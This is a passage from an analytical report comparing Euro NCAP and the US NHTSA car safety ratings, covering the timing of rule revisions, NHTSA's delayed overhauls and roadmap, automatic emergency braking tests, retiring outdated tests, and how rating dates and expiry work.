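A fifth car, the Geely E2, might also qualify, depending on how one reads the compensation rule. It is 8 points short of the 2027 limit for Crash Avoidance, with 9 to spare in Safe Driving and 6 in Crash Protection. It keeps five stars if the rule allows a transfer of up to 5 points from each of those two areas, but drops to four if 5 is the limit for both combined. The Euro NCAP protocol can be read either way, but the choice makes no difference to any of the ten November cars.

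### Whether carmakers hurried to be rated under the old rules

Announcing tougher rules in advance gives carmakers a reason to have their cars tested before the change. Euro NCAP carried out a record 108 tests in 2025 and named the coming change as one of the causes, but it didn't say how much each contributed.

The number of tests rose steeply over the cycle:

| Year | Cars tested | Share of the cycle's tests |
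|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17 | 10% |
| 2024 | 41 | 25% |
| 2025 | 108 | 65% |

Euro NCAP released its largest batch of results for 2025, covering 23 cars, in November, just before the rules changed. It then published no new results for seven months, and by the end of November 2026 it had published results for only 16 cars under the new rules.

New manufacturers and electric cars can explain some of the increase. Euro NCAP tested 63 battery-electric cars in 2025, which was 58 percent of that year's total and more than all the cars it tested in 2024. The number of Chinese cars it tests has grown nearly tenfold since 2021. But those trends didn't stop at the end of 2025, so they can't explain why the number of tests then fell so sharply. The rule change must have affected when cars were tested.

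That doesn't prove carmakers were avoiding the new rules. Laboratories need time to set up new tests and train staff, and a manufacturer may want to study the final protocol before it sends a car. Both would produce a lull in testing after every revision, even if nobody had rushed to test cars before the rules changed. The small number of tests in 2023, the first year of the previous rules, fits both avoidance and these ordinary delays.

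According to Škoda, the Octavia earned five stars in 2019, 2022 and 2025, each the last year before a revision. The timing could be deliberate, since a carmaker that wanted its ratings to last as long as possible under familiar rules would choose those years. But it may also have resulted from the Octavia's own launch and update dates, and the car met the requirements in force each time.

The rule change probably brought some tests forward, but the evidence doesn't show how many, or whether the cars involved were weaker than the rest. Finding out would require the dates on which carmakers nominated their cars, or the scores the 2025 cars would have received under the 2026 rules. Euro NCAP may already have some of those scores. It told Autotouring that it compared the two schemes while developing the new one, apparently by applying the new rules to cars it had tested under the old ones.

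## Why the US program changes more slowly

NHTSA has used the same star formula since model year 2011, while Euro NCAP has revised its requirements at least seven times. NHTSA proposed an overhaul in 2015 but never completed it, and in August 2026 it proposed delaying the next one until late 2029. NHTSA's more formal public consultation explains only part of the difference, because the longest delays came between consultations.

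### Attempts to revise the ratings since 2007

The overhaul that produced today's star ratings went fairly quickly. In January 2007, NHTSA asked for comments on a report about ways to improve the program and announced a public hearing. It decided on the changes in July 2008, and the new ratings began with model year 2011.

On December 16, 2015, NHTSA published a plan for another overhaul, covering the crash tests, crash-avoidance technology and star ratings. Many commenters replied that the plan was too vague to review properly, according to the agency's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024). It lacked performance criteria and relied on unstandardized test devices, so they also doubted that different laboratories would get the same results. NHTSA held a public meeting in October 2018 to restart the discussion but didn't publish another proposal until March 2022.

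The new proposal was narrower. NHTSA wanted to add pass/fail marks for four more kinds of driver assistance and make the existing marks harder to earn. For the star ratings, the agency only asked for ideas, such as a new baseline risk, a points system and half stars.

By then Congress had stepped in. Section 24213 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law on November 15, 2021, required NHTSA to:

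- finish the proceeding it had opened in December 2015;
- publish, within a year, a method for informing buyers about crash-avoidance technology, and another for technology that protects pedestrians and cyclists;
- adopt, within a year and after public comment, a ten-year roadmap for the program, and update it at least every four years.

Each method had to specify which technologies to include, how to test and rate each one, and how those ratings would count toward a car's overall rating.

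NHTSA responded with two decisions in late 2024. On November 25, it added a pass/fail assessment of how well a car's front end protects a pedestrian it hits. On December 3, it added the four driver assistance tests and adopted the roadmap, about two years after the legal deadline. By its own count, it had met two of the four requirements for each method, since it had chosen technologies and tests but no ratings.

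The agency also declared the 2015 proceeding finished because the four technologies had been among the ideas in it. This interprets Congress's request loosely, since the 2015 plan was meant to overhaul the star ratings, which did not change. Consumer Reports nevertheless called the 2024 decisions the biggest advance for the ratings since the program began, and urged the incoming administration to keep to the roadmap.

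### The steps from proposal to rating

Most changes to the program go through the same steps:

1. *Research.* Before it adds a technology, NHTSA wants to see a known safety need, a design that can address it, the potential for such designs to improve safety, and an objective test.
2. *Request for comment.* The agency publishes a proposal and usually gives the public about 60 days to respond. When it proposed in May 2026 to add automatic braking for reversing cars, the carmakers' trade group asked for more time and got another 30 days, according to NHTSA (2026).
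3. *Decision notice.* NHTSA answers the comments in writing and sets a starting date. The 2022 proposal drew more than 4,000 comments, from carmakers, cyclists' groups and people who had lost relatives in crashes, among others.
4. *Test procedure.* The agency publishes detailed instructions for the test, tries them out on current cars and corrects any errors.
5. *Lead time.* The change begins with a later model year, so that manufacturers can adapt their cars and test them.

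Changing the window label takes a more formal process than changing the ratings. NHTSA can change a rating with a decision notice because ratings don't require carmakers to do anything. But the law requires carmakers to put the label on their cars, so changing what it shows takes a regulation. In 2015, Congress ordered a regulation to place crash-avoidance information next to the crash ratings. NHTSA's *Report to Congress* (2024) still listed it as unfinished.

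The next table shows how long the main steps have taken. In the table, each model year starts in September of the previous year, as Insurance Journal (2025) reports for model year 2026.

| Change | Request for comment | Decision | First model year | Request to decision | Decision to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current star formula | January 2007 | July 2008 | 2011 | 17 months | 26 months |
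| Second overhaul of the stars | December 2015 | None | None | – | – |
| Four driver assistance tests | March 2022 | December 2024 | 2026, later postponed to 2027 | 33 months | 9 months, later 21 |

NHTSA made its 2008 decision less than a year and a half after the proposal, with a public hearing in between. The procedure therefore can't account for most of the later delay. Almost nine years passed between the plan of December 2015 and the decisions of late 2024, and NHTSA published no new proposal in the first six. Consultation on the second proposal took only about 30 percent of the whole period.

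The agency is also late with much of its other work. Congress ordered 22 rules from it between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 it had issued six, all late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process*. Officials and outside experts told GAO that the reasons were each administration's priorities, the complexity of the subjects and a lack of resources. GAO added that NHTSA consistently used basic scheduling practices, such as setting milestones, only for the final review of a rule.

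Euro NCAP only rates cars, whereas NHTSA also writes safety law, and the two jobs can interfere with each other. In May 2024 NHTSA issued a legal requirement for automatic emergency braking on new cars. It wanted carmakers to be able to satisfy both the law and the rating with a single system, so it had to make the two sets of tests compatible. It decided on the ratings seven months later. Settling the rating first would have been awkward, though NHTSA doesn't say this is why it waited.

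NHTSA's staff has since shrunk by 30 percent, from a peak of 790 employees in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). That could slow the next overhaul, but it can't explain why the last attempt stalled, since the agency finally made its decisions in 2024, when its staff was largest.

### The postponement of 2025

Both decisions from late 2024 were due to take effect with model year 2026. On April 25, 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents nearly all major carmakers, asked for a delay of at least a year.

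The Alliance's best argument was that NHTSA had not published the test procedures for pedestrian protection. The agency had said it would stay close to Euro NCAP's procedures, but carmakers still couldn't know whether results they had paid for would count, or which models needed a different hood or bumper. The Alliance also objected to the short notice, because manufacturers would have to buy test equipment and rearrange laboratory schedules as well as redesign cars. It argued that buyers would learn little from the new marks if few models were ready.

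The carmakers also complained that pass/fail marks don't let buyers compare cars that perform differently and give manufacturers no reward for small improvements. NHTSA agreed that comparative ratings would be useful, but it was still researching how to present them and didn't want to wait until it had finished. It replied that the marks had worked before. Fewer than 5 percent of vehicles met its criteria for automatic braking in an imminent crash when it added that test, and over 80 percent of model year 2023 vehicles did.

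NHTSA granted the carmakers' main request. On September 19, 2025, the month the changes were due to begin, it announced that it would postpone them to model year 2027, and it published the missing pedestrian procedures as a follow-up. The agency also had its own reasons for the delay, and would have had trouble starting on time even without the carmakers' letter. It hadn't finished trying out the new tests on model year 2025 cars, and it was still building two databases for the results and rewriting its website.

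Safety advocates saw the delay as one more in a long series. In the National Consumers League's *NHTSA Delays Updates to the Five-Star Safety Rating Program*, Daniel Greene said, "Safety delayed is safety denied." He called the five-star rating a participation trophy and wanted NHTSA to make the updates the law required. Road deaths support the advocates' sense of urgency. Between 2001 and 2021, US deaths of people in passenger vehicles fell by 18 percent, from 32,043 to 26,325, while pedestrian deaths rose by 51 percent, from 4,901 to 7,388. The US ratings did not measure how well a car protects the people it hits.

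The carmakers were right about pedestrian protection, because an agency can't fairly ask manufacturers to report results from a test it hasn't defined. Their case was weaker for driver assistance, because NHTSA had published the test procedures with its decision. Carmakers had also known since March 2022 which four technologies the agency wanted to add.

Short notice alone doesn't explain the postponement either, since Euro NCAP went ahead with its 2026 scheme even though carmakers had the complete rules for less than a year. But the nine months NHTSA originally gave was unusually short by American standards. When NHTSA decided in November 2015 to add its first automatic braking marks, it started them with model year 2018, about 22 months later. The postponement gave carmakers 21 months, close to what they were used to.

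Despite the postponement, buyers still got some of the new driver assistance information for model year 2026, because NHTSA gave the new marks to any car whose manufacturer reported that it passed. NHTSA gave no such early credit for pedestrian protection, so that information arrived a year late. The first pedestrian results came out on September 18, 2026, and showed that 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the criteria, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*. The announcement doesn't give the number of models that failed or that manufacturers chose not to submit, so it is too early to tell how well the new mark distinguishes between cars.

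*NHTSA Delays Implementing Updates to the Five-Star Safety Ratings Program (NCAP)*, a client note from the law firm Sidley, presents the delay as an example of NHTSA's recent willingness to push back dates it has already settled. NHTSA did so again within a year.

### The roadmap moves back

The 2024 roadmap set a year for each step of every planned change, from research to the first model year. NHTSA had set late 2027 as the start date for nearly all the changes affecting the star ratings: a rating for crash avoidance, new ratings for crash protection and for the safety of people outside the car, a new overall rating, and a window label showing them all. The crash protection ratings were also to use more advanced dummies and a new angled frontal crash test.

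On August 17, 2026, the agency proposed to replace this schedule with one for 2026 to 2035 and to retire two older tests. *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), by the federal policy tracking service PRIA, summarizes the main changes. The table compares the proposed schedule changes with the dates in the 2024 roadmap. A change that starts in the last quarter of a year applies to the next model year.

| Planned change | 2024 roadmap | 2026 proposal | Delay |
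|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-avoidance rating | Late 2027 | Late 2028 | 1 year |
| New ratings for crash protection, people outside the car and overall safety | Late 2027 | Late 2029 | 2 years |
| New window label | Late 2027 | Late 2029 | 2 years |
| Monitoring for drowsy drivers | Late 2031 | Late 2035 | 4 years |
| Speed assistance | Research until 2028, no starting date | Research until 2031, start in 2035 | 3 years for the research |

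The new star ratings were a little under three years away when NHTSA adopted the roadmap, and twenty months later, under the proposed schedule, they were a little over three years away. The crash-avoidance rating would also arrive a year before the label meant to show it, so at first buyers would probably have to look it up online.

Section 24213 doesn't prevent this. It requires NHTSA to have a roadmap and update it at least every four years, and a proposal after 20 months is well within that limit. But Congress set deadlines in the section only for publishing plans and methods, and NHTSA describes none for putting new star ratings on cars. An update that moves every date in the roadmap can therefore still comply.

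NHTSA was already behind before it proposed the new schedule. It had planned in its 2024 roadmap to request comment in 2025 on automatic braking for reversing cars, but did not publish the request until late May 2026. In March 2024, GAO had noted that updates to the program were still in progress after more than a decade, and recommended that the agency tell the public about its progress and delays (GAO 2024).

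Comments on the new schedule closed on October 16, 2026, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have issued a decision since. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the agency proposed in late November to postpone carmakers' deadline for meeting the related legal requirement on automatic braking from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had progressed less than expected. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary.

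If the legal deadline moves to 2031, the ratings will matter more, because until then the pass/fail marks for automatic braking will be the agency's main way of encouraging carmakers to meet the tougher standard early.

Congress may also intervene again. According to Congress.wiki, a House bill that Brett Guthrie introduced in February 2026 would create an office to run and expand the program. If that office had no other duties, the program would no longer compete with lawmaking for staff and attention, which is one plausible cause of delay. The program would still be vulnerable to changes in an administration's priorities.

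### The interval between overhauls

NHTSA has completed one overhaul of the American star rating. It introduced the stars for model year 1994 and adopted a new method of calculating them for model year 2011, 17 years later. If the next overhaul arrives in late 2029, it will apply to model year 2030, 19 years after the first. Euro NCAP now revises its requirements every three years, about six times as often. Ellway and colleagues note that it has already set its next two revisions for 2029 and 2032.

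Euro NCAP also took 17 years to change the whole structure of its rating. It introduced its four areas and overall rating in 2009 and replaced the areas with four stages in 2026. Rebuilding a rating seems to be slow for anyone. Euro NCAP differs from the US program because it kept adding tests and tightening limits that counted toward the stars between those two changes.

NHTSA did some of this during its first interval, when it added the side crash and rollover ratings. Since model year 2011, it has added only separate pass/fail marks that don't affect the stars, so a car can fail every new driver assistance test and still get five stars.

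Lowering the 15 percent baseline would be quicker, because it needs no new dummy, crash test or laboratory equipment. If the decision took as long as the one in 2008, NHTSA could make it in about a year and a half. Instead, NHTSA has tied the new stars to new dummies, a new crash test and a new label, so the stars can't change until the slowest of these is ready. Combining the changes spares buyers the confusion of stars that change meaning twice in a few years. But after 17 model years under one formula, a temporary fix might well have been worth some confusion.

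### What the slower process buys

The clearest benefit of the US process is a public record, which Euro NCAP doesn't have to keep. Anyone can read what the carmakers asked for in April 2025, which of their arguments NHTSA accepted, and why it rejected the others. NHTSA also answers to Congress, which can order it to act and can have GAO examine its work.

A record makes the carmakers' influence visible but doesn't reduce it. They got their extra year in 2025 and their extra 30 days in 2026. Congress has also set deadlines more easily than it has enforced them. The roadmap was two years late, and if the window label changes in late 2029, that will be about 14 years after Congress ordered the rule.

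Public comments can also improve a test. Critics of the 2015 plan pointed to real gaps, and a rating that depends on which laboratory runs the test would be unfair to carmakers and useless to buyers. But the agency could have answered the same objections with a better proposal in 2017 as easily as in 2022.

The other benefit is that stable ratings let buyers compare used cars with new ones. The comparison is less useful when nearly all cars have four or five stars. NHTSA could also preserve it under a new baseline by recalculating older cars' stars.

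The US program's slower pace has not given carmakers a more predictable schedule, although the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, in its comments on the 2022 proposal, praised the program for introducing new technology in a "structured and predictable manner". A company designing a car for late 2029 has known since 2022 that Euro NCAP plans to revise its tests that year. NHTSA first gave a date of late 2027 for its new stars and now proposes late 2029, but it has not made a final decision on the date or the formula.

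## Adding crash-avoidance tests and retiring old ones

When a program's crash tests no longer distinguish between cars, it can make those tests harder or measure something new. Since about 2010, Euro NCAP and NHTSA have increasingly tested *active safety*, technology that helps avoid a crash. Euro NCAP counts the results toward its stars, while NHTSA awards separate check marks. Programs also need to drop tests that are no longer useful, and in August 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping two.

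### Finding a test that tells cars apart

The search for new tests usually starts with crashes that still kill people despite good ratings. US pedestrian deaths rose 72 percent between 2009 and 2024, according to IIHS figures cited by Consumer Reports (2026), and the star ratings do not cover pedestrian safety.

Even a test for a serious safety problem doesn't help buyers choose between cars if every car passes or every car fails. The entropy of a pass/fail result is highest, at 1 bit, when half of all cars pass. For forward collision warning, 6 percent of cars passed in 2011 and 92 percent in 2023, which gives 0.33 and 0.40 bits. Buyers learned little from the check mark in either year, but in 2011 nearly every carmaker still had one to gain. A program meant to change cars should therefore add a test while few of them pass, and toughen or drop it once most do.

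Raising the speed is one way to make a braking test harder. A car that brakes at 0.9 g needs about 7 meters to stop from 40 kilometers per hour, 28 meters from 80 and 44 meters from 100, so at higher speeds its sensors must detect an obstacle from much farther away. Changing the target's position or the lighting can also expose differences between cars. When NHTSA studied automatic braking for reversing cars, some models avoided a target moving in from the near side as little as 6 percent of the time. Consumer Reports asked the agency to include that condition and tests in the dark in its final test.

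### Automatic emergency braking, from research to law

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or both to measure the distance to an obstacle and how fast the car is approaching it. Dividing the distance by the approach speed gives the time left before impact. At 50 kilometers per hour, a stopped car 20 meters ahead is 1.4 seconds away. The system first warns the driver. It then brakes if the driver doesn't react, or brakes harder if the driver presses the pedal too gently.

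Euro NCAP first recognized such systems in 2010 with separate awards for promising technologies, before it had a standard test for them. The table shows the later steps in Europe and the US.

| Step | Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The program starts to reward it | 2014, in the stars | Model year 2018, with check marks |
| The program adds tougher tests | Pedestrians 2016, cyclists 2018, motorcycles and crossing traffic 2023 | Higher speeds and pedestrians, model year 2027 |
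| The law requires it | 2022 | September 2029, or 2031 under the latest proposal |

Europe took eight years to go from awarding rating points for automatic braking to requiring it by law, and the US will take at least eleven. The date of the European requirement comes from Streetsblog USA's *Feds Propose Automatic Braking Rule But It's Not Strong Enough, Advocates Warn* (2023).

In the US, automatic braking spread quickly after NHTSA introduced its check mark, but the mark doesn't fully explain the spread, because 20 carmakers had promised in 2016 to make the technology standard by 2022. Automatic braking was already common when NHTSA wrote its legal requirement in 2024, so the agency could demand much better performance than most systems then offered.

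Carmakers resisted that demand. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked NHTSA to reconsider, got only small changes, and sued in January 2025. The court put the case on hold while the new administration reviewed the rule.

In November 2026, NHTSA proposed the two-year delay partly because of its own rating tests, in which model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of the technology. Both claims can be true, since a car can have automatic braking and still fail the tougher tests. NHTSA's early results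 suggest that the new check marks will separate cars well for a few years.

The automatic braking tests probably won't distinguish between new cars for long after the law takes effect. NHTSA made its rating tests compatible with the legally required ones, and the top speed in its rating test, 62 miles per hour, is also the highest at which the law requires a car to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. Once every new car has to meet that standard, passing the rating test will show little more than that a car is legal. The same thing has already happened with electronic stability control and rear cameras. NHTSA added them to its recommended technologies in 2011 and 2013, respectively, but the law now requires both, and neither was still on the list by 2025.

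### What automatic braking does to crashes

IIHS has found that automatic braking roughly halves the rate at which cars hit the vehicle ahead. Few cars meet the tougher legal standard yet, so its effect has only been forecast. Harris and colleagues report that NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

In a 2018 IIHS study described by Consumer Reports, vehicles with a rear camera, parking sensors and rear automatic braking had 78 percent fewer police-reported backing crashes than vehicles with none of the three. Adding automatic braking to a camera and sensors reduced the rate by 62 percent. This implies that the camera and sensors alone cut crashes by about 42 percent, and that automatic braking then cut the remaining 58 percent to 22 percent (0.58 × 0.38).

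The 62 percent figure can't be applied directly to deaths. The US had about 111,000 backing crashes a year from 2017 to 2022, but they killed an average of only 69 people each year, 36 of them in crashes involving pedestrians, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Eyes Pedestrian Braking Scores for New Cars* (2026). Most of the crashes in the IIHS study must therefore have been minor. A system that reliably stops for a parked car may still miss a small child, so NHTSA has good reason to test with pedestrian mannequins.

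### Check marks or stars

The 2026 Tesla Model Y was the first model to pass all four driver assistance tests that NHTSA added in 2024: automatic braking for pedestrians, lane keeping assistance, blind spot warning and blind spot intervention. It also passed the four older tests, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Tesla Model Y Is the First Vehicle*. The result covers only cars built on or after November 12, 2025, so Model Ys from the same model year can have different results. NHTSA mostly learns about passes from manufacturers, so some rivals might also have been able to pass.

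None of those eight passes affects the Model Y's star rating. But under Euro NCAP's 2026 scheme, a car without automatic braking would lose the 60 points for avoiding frontal collisions, leaving it with at most 40 of 100 for Crash Avoidance. That is enough for two stars before any compensation from other stages.

NHTSA's proposal of May 2026 would add another check mark, for cars that brake automatically when a pedestrian is behind them. The tests use an adult mannequin and one the size of a two-year-old, standing still or moving, while the car reverses at 2.5 or 5 miles per hour. To pass, a car must:

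- avoid touching the mannequin;
- sound a warning before it brakes;
- turn the system on again every time the car starts;
- keep the brakes on until the path is clear or the driver deliberately overrides them.

The test has 20 conditions with one trial each, and a car must pass them all. Consumer Reports supports the new test but objects that a system that passes in 19 conditions would get the same credit as one that fails in all 20. It suggests running several trials per condition and requiring a car to pass most of them. The table shows how much this could matter, assuming that trials are equally hard and independent.

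| Chance of passing any one trial | Chance of the check mark, one trial per condition | Chance of the check mark, best of three |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 99% |
| 95% | 36% | 86% |
| 80% | 1% | 11% |

With single trials, a system that works 95 percent of the time would usually fail. That may be the right standard when the mannequin represents a toddler, but buyers couldn't tell that system from a useless one.

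NHTSA answered a similar complaint from carmakers in 2025 by pointing out that buyers can count the marks. Under the 2024 rules a car can earn from zero to six, which is a finer scale than five stars. But counting gives blind spot warning the same weight as braking for a pedestrian at night. The marks also appear only on the agency's website, so a buyer reading a window label sees just the stars.

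More detailed results for automatic braking might take almost no extra work. In each scenario, NHTSA starts at the lowest speed, goes up step by step and stops testing if the car hits the target, so it already learns the speed at which a car fails and could publish it. A missing check mark can mean that a car failed, that the carmaker didn't submit it or that its results are pending. The new pedestrian protection results distinguish failures from the other two cases.

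Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to include crash avoidance in the stars. The current formula could account for this, because a person's overall risk is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance of injury in that crash. The invented car from the earlier example had a relative risk of 0.73 in frontal crashes. If automatic braking prevented 20 percent of those crashes, that risk would fall to 0.58, and the car's overall score would fall from 0.66 to 0.60. The version with a higher center of gravity, which missed five stars at 0.69, would improve to 0.63 and get its fifth star.

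This would require reliable estimates of how many crashes each system prevents, which take years of crash data. Nearly all new cars have automatic braking, so it would also raise nearly all their scores, and even more cars would get five stars unless NHTSA lowered its baseline too. Euro NCAP doesn't need such estimates because it awards points for test performance. But its choice of 60 points for frontal collisions and 20 for lane departures is partly a judgment, and a different choice could change a car's stars.

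### Why old tests have to go

A test that every car passes still costs money to run. In a points system, it also makes the other tests count for less. Suppose 40 of the 100 points in a stage come from tests in which every car gets full marks. A car that needs 80 points has to earn only 40 of the other 60, or 67 percent. If the program dropped the easy tests and scaled the rest up to 100 points, the car would need 80 percent on the remaining tests.

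NHTSA's August 2026 proposal would retire the "fishhook", a sharp steering test in the rollover rating. A machine turns the steering wheel hard one way and then the other, and testers check whether the wheels on one side lift off the ground. In 2000, Congress ordered a rollover test with a moving car, according to NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program; Rollover Resistance* (2003). Electronic stability control later made skids much less likely by braking individual wheels when a car starts to skid. NHTSA has required it on light vehicles built since September 2011, according to *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025).

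According to PRIA, NHTSA considers the fishhook test no longer needed. The agency would rely instead on the steering maneuver in the legal test for stability control, and would still base the rollover stars on a car's width and center of gravity. Every new car must already pass the legal test, so it can't help buyers choose. But if hardly any new cars still tip up in the fishhook test, buyers would lose almost nothing when it is dropped. The main risk is that a tall vehicle could pass the legal test but tip up in the fishhook, and NHTSA could check for this by occasionally running the old test.

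The other tests on the list check whether a side airbag could hurt someone sitting too close to it, such as a child asleep against the door. NHTSA has different objections to these tests. PRIA reports that the results are hard to reproduce and that the procedures have not shown a correlation with real injuries. Manufacturers must also submit results for up to 30 test positions per vehicle.

Poor reproducibility is a sound reason to drop a test. The missing correlation is harder to interpret, because a successful test can also produce it. If carmakers redesigned their airbags until all of them did well, cars' test results would differ little and injuries would be rare, so a correlation would be hard to detect. NHTSA says that these tests, like the fishhook, have done their job, but the lack of correlation can't show whether they made airbags safer or never measured the danger properly. Data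 on older cars with worse results might show which is true.

A rating program can drop a test much faster than it can add one, because carmakers don't need two years' notice to stop preparing for a test. NHTSA proposed to drop the fishhook test starting with model year 2027, which began in September 2026, before the comment period closed in October.

### Alerts that drivers switch off

Drivers complain that some safety systems beep too often or brake and steer for no good reason. If they switch these systems off, a car can earn points for technology that its owner never uses. Suppose one system prevents half of the relevant crashes while it is on, but 30 percent of drivers disable it, so it prevents 35 percent overall. A gentler system that prevents 40 percent while it is on, and that 5 percent of drivers disable, would prevent 38 percent overall. A test that measures only crashes avoided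 on a track would still give the first system a higher score.

NHTSA's tests are open to this criticism. Of the 19 conditions for braking without the driver's help, 18 test whether the car brakes when it should, and only one tests for false alarms. In that one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road and must not brake harder than 0.25 g. The agency also requires an audible warning before the car brakes. For rear automatic braking, Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to study which warnings get drivers' attention without annoying them so much that they turn the system off. Having the system turn itself back on at every start protects drivers who forget to do it, but may annoy the others even more.

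Autocar's *New NCAP crash tests target "annoying" ADAS, reward buttons* reports that Euro NCAP responded in 2026 by adding road tests and rewarding "smoothness and intuitiveness". EU law has required speed assistance on new types of car since 2022, so the road tests of speed-limit recognition check how well a mandatory feature works. The European Transport Safety Council (2026), a campaign group, welcomed the road tests because the technology depends on accurate maps and cameras. It wants the EU to base its next safety law on the new rating criteria.

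The road tests have not yet kept cars with inaccurate systems from getting the top grade. The AION UT got the speed limit wrong almost one time in three and still has five stars, though many drivers would probably want to switch such a system off. The higher thresholds for Safe Driving in 2027 and 2028 should make such errors more likely to lower a car's rating.

### The price of small cars

Carmakers also object that new criteria make cars more expensive, which matters most for small, cheap models. A radar costs about as much in a small car as in a luxury SUV, so it raises the small car's price by a larger percentage. Dacia, Renault's low-price brand, has made this argument about Euro NCAP's requirements. According to Harris and colleagues, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation said that the US legal requirement for automatic braking would make vehicles more expensive without really improving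 safety.

Higher prices could make roads more dangerous if they keep people in older cars. Suppose a new small car has 20 percent less injury risk than the used car its buyer would otherwise drive, and extra equipment would cut the new car's risk by another 5 percent. If the used car's risk is 1, the equipment lowers risk by 0.04 for each person who still buys the new car and raises it by 0.20 for each person who can no longer afford it. The equipment does more harm than good if it prices out more than one buyer in six (0.04 / 0.24). The true limit would be higher, because this calculation leaves out pedestrians and people in other cars, whom automatic braking also protects.

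Unlike a law, a rating lets a manufacturer sell a cheap car with three stars and lets buyers decide whether more safety equipment is worth the money. Euro NCAP's optional second rating helps buyers decide by showing what a safety pack adds, as it did for the Cupra Raval. In practice this freedom is limited, because company fleets often insist on five stars, and it disappears when a rating criterion becomes law. The affordability objection is therefore stronger against legal requirements than against ratings, and it weakens once most cheap cars already have the technology.

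## Dated ratings, expiry and what buyers are told

Each time a program adds or drops a test, its stars change meaning, so buyers need a way to tell old stars from new ones. Euro NCAP and ANCAP put a year on every rating and set a date after which carmakers can no longer use it to promote newly built cars. The American window label has no expiry date. About half the people in an ANCAP survey knew what the year meant, but there seems to be no good evidence on whether the year affects what people buy.

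### What the year on a rating means

Five Euro NCAP stars mean that a car met the requirements of the year it was rated, so five stars from 2022 and five from 2026 reflect different requirements. Euro NCAP's *How to Read the Stars* tells buyers that comparing ratings from different years is only meaningful if the changes in between were minor. The changes for 2026 were large, so *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* (2026), from the British buyer's guide The Car Expert, warns against comparing the new ratings directly with older ones.

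If each revision is harder than the last, a car that earned five stars in 2026 would also have earned five in 2022, so the newer five-star rating means more. But buyers can't use stars alone to rank a four-star car from 2026 against a five-star car from 2022, because the newer car may have lost its fifth star on a test the older one was never given.

The year on a rating can also be well before the car goes on sale. A corporate twin, the same car sold under another brand, gets the original's date stamp. Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) allows this until the end of the three-year period after the one in which the original earned its rating. A twin that goes on sale in 2031 could therefore have a 2026 date stamp. The stamp correctly identifies the tests, but a buyer who reads it as the model's launch year would think the model is five years older than it is.

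### How long a rating lasts

Euro NCAP ratings from 2023 onward are valid for the rest of the three-year period in which the car earned them, plus the next two periods, so all ratings from the same period expire together.

| Date of rating | Criteria | Rating expires | Time valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 2023–2025 | End of 2031 | 9 years |
| December 2025 | 2023–2025 | End of 2031 | 6 years |
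| January 2026 | 2026–2028 | End of 2034 | 9 years |
| December 2028 | 2026–2028 | End of 2034 | 6 years |

ANCAP prints the rating criteria, year of testing and expiry date next to the stars. Its *BMW iX3* page lists the 2026–2028 criteria, testing in 2026 and expiry in December 2034. The iX3 got its rating in July 2026, so BMW can use it for almost eight and a half years.

Euro NCAP's advice to buyers gives a shorter period, "up to six years" from the award. This advice is probably out of date, because six years was the limit in an earlier version of Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating* rules. A buyer who relied on it would think the iX3's rating ends in July 2032.

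The longer validity gives carmakers a reason to test early in a period. A company that had its car rated in December 2025 rather than a month later avoided the new tests but gave up three years of validity. This weakens the incentive to get cars rated just before the rules change, although it matters little for a model that the company will replace within six years.

Ratings from the easiest year of a period also last as long as those from the hardest. None of the nine five-star cars from November 2026 would earn five stars under the 2028 limits, yet all nine can keep their stars until the end of 2034. By then, Euro NCAP plans to have revised its tests twice more. The label "2026–2028" covers cars that faced different limits, so buyers also need to know the exact year of a rating and that the limits rose.

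Both programs recommend choosing a car with a date stamp no more than six years old. From 2033, the iX3's rating will therefore be older than ANCAP recommends but still valid.

ANCAP's *What do the star ratings mean?* tells owners that their car's rating "never expires". The validity period only limits how long a manufacturer can use the rating to promote newly built cars. If BMW still builds an unchanged iX3 in January 2035 and no one has reassessed it, that car will be unrated, while an identical one built in December 2034 keeps its five stars. This makes more sense as pressure on BMW, which can still improve the cars it is about to build, than as a description of the cars.

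The word "unrated" covers both cars whose ratings have expired and cars that no one has ever tested. ANCAP tells buyers that an unrated vehicle's safety performance is unknown. That isn't true of a car whose rating has expired, because the program crashed several cars of that model and published the results.

ANCAP phased in expiry dates from the end of 2022, when ratings from 2015 or earlier lapsed. According to Carsales, an Australian car site, popular models such as the Mazda CX-3 and Mitsubishi ASX became unrated. In Drive's *Five-star safety ratings at risk for Mitsubishi Triton, Nissan Navara, Toyota Prado*, ANCAP's chief executive, Carla Hoorweg, said older ratings could confuse buyers and lead them to compare vehicles designed for different protocols.

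A rating can also end early. Every 12 months, Euro NCAP asks the manufacturer to confirm that the car's hardware and software are unchanged, or that any changes would not have lowered the result by much. The manufacturer should also report the changes in a facelift (a partial update of a model already on sale) about four months ahead. If it reports nothing, Euro NCAP may assume that the new version no longer deserves the rating.

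Used-car buyers in Australia and New Zealand can also consult ratings from Monash University's accident research center. The center bases them on police reports and other crash records, and generally rates a model once it is at least six years old, according to ANCAP's *Frequently Asked Questions*. These ratings need no crash test, but they come too late for anyone buying the model new.

### The American window label

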